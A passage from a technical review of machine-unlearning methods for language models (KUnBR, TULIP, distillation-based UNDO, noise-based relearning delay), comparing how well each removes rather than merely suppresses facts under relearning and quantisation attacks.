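2. Divide the layers into eight blocks and choose six with large forget gradients.
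3. Insert a chosen block from the unlearned model into the original model, and freeze everything else.
4. Continue unlearning, so that only the inserted block can change.
5. Return the block to the unlearned model and repeat with the next one.

In the two-weight model, this would produce removal. Suppose unlearning has reached $a = 0$, $b = 3.87$. Inserting $b$ into the original model, where $a = 1$, restores an output of 3.87. Because the later weight $a$ is now frozen, gradient descent can't block the output by shrinking $a$ as it did before, and the loss can fall to zero only if $b$ does.

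A block of several transformer layers can suppress a fact in more ways than a single weight can. For example, it can store the fact in its first layer and cancel it in its last. In the ResNet-18 experiment, too, suppression occurred even though the late layers were frozen. Re-insertion therefore prevents later layers from blocking the fact during each round, but layers within the block can still do so.

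The table compares KUnBR with plain gradient difference on Llama 3 8B under Deeb and Roger's split test. Removing re-insertion from KUnBR leaves exactly gradient difference, so the comparison is also an ablation.

| Forget set | Gradient difference | KUnBR without the first step | KUnBR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random birthdays | 64.9 → 80.2 | 46.4 → 54.1 | 36.9 → 43.9 |
| Hazardous knowledge | 30.5 → 62.4 | 29.9 → 56.6 | 29.2 → 38.8 |
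| Years | 25.9 → 68.3 | 25.9 → 36.7 | 25.9 → 36.0 |
| MMLU facts | 35.0 → 57.6 | 36.3 → 40.7 | 16.5 → 28.0 |

On Years, both methods unlearned equally well before the attack, and re-insertion lowered accuracy after the attack from 68.3% to 36.0%. This is good evidence that re-insertion changes more than the output. The birthday result is less convincing, because gradient difference had lowered accuracy only from 99.3% to 64.9% before the attack, whereas Deeb and Roger found that it could nearly remove birthdays. On another model, Zephyr-7B, KUnBR and gradient difference ended at almost the same accuracy on birthdays, 47.1% and 46.5%.

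Guo and colleagues also report that unlearning worked poorly when they updated only the last two layers, even though the forget gradient rises sharply there, but they give no scores. In a related test, re-inserting only blocks near the output produced no significant fall in forget accuracy, while choosing blocks by gradient size, with the last two layers excluded, worked much better. These results bear directly on premise 2 because they show that a steep slope at the start does not guarantee that a direction leads to a low loss. The slope may flatten after a short distance, or the retain loss may oppose further movement.

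The same result casts doubt on how KUnBR chooses its blocks. Guo and colleagues use gradient size to measure how much knowledge a layer contains, but they exclude the last two layers because they think the large gradients there come from producing the output. Large gradients in other layers could have the same cause. The choice of blocks may hardly matter, though, since the method trains six of the seven blocks left after the exclusion.

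KUnBR seems to have preserved general performance. After unlearning hazardous knowledge, KUnBR and gradient difference both scored 40.2 on a reasoning test, and KUnBR scored slightly higher on a test of facts, 52.3 against 50.2. But the study reports no scores for the original models, and its four scores for KUnBR after unlearning Years are identical to those for RMU, which looks like a copying error.

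### Unlearning where the answer forms

In *TULIP*, Kim, Shen and colleagues (2026) separate the layers that form an answer from those that read it out. They took a Llama-3.1-8B model trained on all the TOFU biographies and a model retrained without 5% of the authors. While the retrained model processed a question about one of the excluded authors, they replaced its hidden state after a given layer with the fully trained model's, then ran its remaining layers.

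The retrained model alone predicted 61% of the answer tokens correctly, since many words in an answer are easy to guess. With the transplanted state, it predicted all of them correctly. The retrained model's later layers had never learned the facts, so the information must have come from the transplanted state. This test is better than a transplant into a model that already knows the fact, because such a model might complete the answer itself.

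The perfect score is unsurprising for a state taken from the last layer, where only the unembedding matrix remains. The layer at which the transplant begins to work matters more. Kim and colleagues define the boundary between formation and readout as the first layer where the transplant succeeds and continues to succeed at every later layer. They found that this boundary varied widely between tokens, so a method that acts on one fixed layer will act too early for some answers and too late for others.

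TULIP estimates the boundary without a retrained model. It applies the unembedding matrix to the hidden state at each layer and takes the first layer $\hat\ell$ from which the correct token stays on top. It then trains the normalised hidden state at that layer to be at right angles to the token's row $w_t$:

$$L_{\text{forget}} = \mathbb{E}_{D_f}\left[\cos^2\!\left(h_{\hat\ell}(x),\, w_t\right)\right]$$

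TULIP's forget loss has no gradient beyond the boundary, so it cannot train blocking into the readout layers for any token. A retain term holds the hidden states of other text in place at every layer.

However, it doesn't confine training to early layers. When Kim and colleagues used the same fixed layer for all tokens, forgetting worked best near the second-to-last layer. The estimated boundary may also be too late, because direct decoding reveals almost nothing about what early layers contain. And a hidden state at right angles to $w_t$ could still hold the fact along another direction.

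Forget quality in the next table is the $p$-value of a test that compares the unlearned model with the retrained one, based on the probabilities each assigns to right and wrong answers. Higher values mean less evidence that the two models differ. LUNAR is a method that steers hidden states towards those of refusals.

| Method | No attack | Reworded questions | 8-bit rounding | 4-bit rounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
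| NPO | 0.24 | 0.06 | 0.17 | 0.24 |
| RMU | 0.14 | 0.18 | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| LUNAR | 0.54 | 0.34 | 0.64 | 0.45 |
| TULIP | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.92 | 0.30 |

TULIP came much closer to the retrained model than the others did, except after 4-bit rounding. Kim and colleagues suggest that a change along a single direction is too localised to survive this rounding. That would mean TULIP had made a small change near the original weights rather than removed the fact. Results were mixed for models of other sizes. With a 3-billion-parameter model and 10% of the authors to forget, TULIP scored 0.16 and LUNAR 0.37.

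The TULIP model's wrong answers are perhaps better evidence. When asked to name a fictional geology author from Karachi, it gave the same wrong name as the retrained model, while the RMU model still gave the right one. There is no particular reason to expect that match from a model that had only learned to avoid the right answer.

On TOFU, TULIP matched or beat the other methods on general performance. On hazardous biology questions, it lowered Zephyr-7B's accuracy from 64.7% to 37.0%, and the model's MMLU score fell from 58.9% to 52.8%. The forerunner of RMU had lowered the same model's accuracy to 29.3% and its MMLU score by only 1.5 points, but Kim and colleagues made the task harder by using retain texts closer to the forget set.

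They also applied other methods' losses at the estimated boundary. For gradient difference, general usefulness rose from 0.80 to 0.94, about the level of the retrained model, but forget quality stayed below 0.001. Keeping the forget loss out of the readout layers therefore prevented much of the damage, but the loss still did not remove the facts. TULIP's results are closer to the behaviour of a retrained model, but it was tested with rewording and rounding rather than relearning attacks, so we don't know whether the facts would return quickly.

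### Starting from a fresh or noised model

All these methods start from the original weights, which are probably closer to a model that blocks the answer than to one that lacks the knowledge. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of the starting point directly in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*. Distillation trains one model, the student, to reproduce the output probabilities of another, the teacher. Their teacher had never seen the forget data. One student started from a model that had learned those data, and another from random weights.

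Both students learned to match the teacher almost exactly. When the researchers then fine-tuned all three models on the forget data, the student that had started from the model that had the ability regained it quickly. The teacher and the student with random starting weights both learned it slowly, at about the same rate.

A forget loss on outputs can't have a better target than the complete output probabilities of a model that never saw the data. The student that started with the knowledge still kept it when trained on this target. This is the strongest evidence that the starting point, and not just a badly chosen loss, produces suppression. It doesn't show whether nearness or steepness is responsible, since both depend on where training starts. It also doesn't show that blocking came before removal, only that training ended with the knowledge blocked.

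In practice nobody has such a teacher, so Lee, Foote and colleagues first apply a standard unlearning method to a model and then distil it into a student. The teacher may still contain the knowledge, but if its outputs never reveal it, a student with random weights cannot learn it from them. Distillation can therefore turn suppression into removal, although any knowledge that the teacher's outputs do reveal can pass to the student.

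Training a student from random weights costs a lot of computing. A cheaper version, called UNDO, starts the student from a damaged copy of the unlearned model:

$$\theta_{\text{student}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{unlearned}} + \alpha\,\varepsilon$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is random noise and $\alpha$ sets how much of it replaces the old weights. More noise destroys more of the hidden knowledge, but it also destroys more of everything else, and distillation then has to rebuild that. If blocking has left the two-weight model at $a = 0$, $b = 3.87$, setting $\alpha = 0.5$ reduces the stored fact $b$ to about 1.94 plus noise. The output weight $a$ recovers at a speed equal to $b$, so relearning starts about half as fast.

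On language and arithmetic tasks, UNDO at its strongest setting produced models as robust as ones retrained from scratch on filtered data. It used 60% to 80% of the computing that retraining did, a modest reduction for a method meant to avoid retraining. A larger benefit is that UNDO needs labels for only about 0.01% of the pretraining data, whereas filtering requires classifying all of it. With less computing, UNDO either damages the model more or makes the unlearning less robust.

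*Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* adds noise throughout training instead. Written with $\gamma$ for the share of the old weights that each step keeps, the update is

$$\theta_t = \gamma\,\theta_{t-1} + (1-\gamma)\,\varepsilon_t - \eta\,\nabla L_r + c\,\eta\,\nabla L_f$$

where $L_r$ and $L_f$ are the ordinary losses on the retain and forget sets, $c$ is a weight between 0 and 1, and $\varepsilon_t$ is a fresh random draw at every step. Because the draws are independent, they mostly cancel. With $\gamma = 0.999$, about 37% of the original weights would remain after 1,000 steps without any gradients, while the accumulated noise would be only about 2% as large as a single draw. The method therefore acts mainly as strong weight decay. Decay erodes a stored fact even when the forget loss has no gradient for it, and the retain loss has to rebuild everything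 worth keeping.

The paper measures success by relearning convergence delay, the sum of a model's excess error over all the steps of relearning. If two models start with an excess error of 0.8, and the error halves at each step in one but falls by only 10% in the other, their delays are 1.6 and 8. The method aims to raise an upper bound on this delay. The bound is the initial excess loss multiplied by a number describing how unevenly the loss curves in different directions. Raising the bound does not guarantee a longer delay. Gradient ascent also raises it just by increasing the initial loss, so a model could do well on this measure through deeper suppression.

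The results with distillation and noise suggest that durable unlearning requires large changes to the weights, yet CIR produced durable results with almost no damage to ordinary text. The kind of knowledge removed may explain the difference. CIR targeted a few hundred separate facts, whose loss would hardly affect other text, whereas Lee, Foote and colleagues removed broad abilities, which probably depend on many weights that the model also uses elsewhere. But CIR has only withstood retraining on other facts, while the noised students withstood retraining on the forgotten ability itself. Running that harder test on CIR models would show whether the small change was enough.
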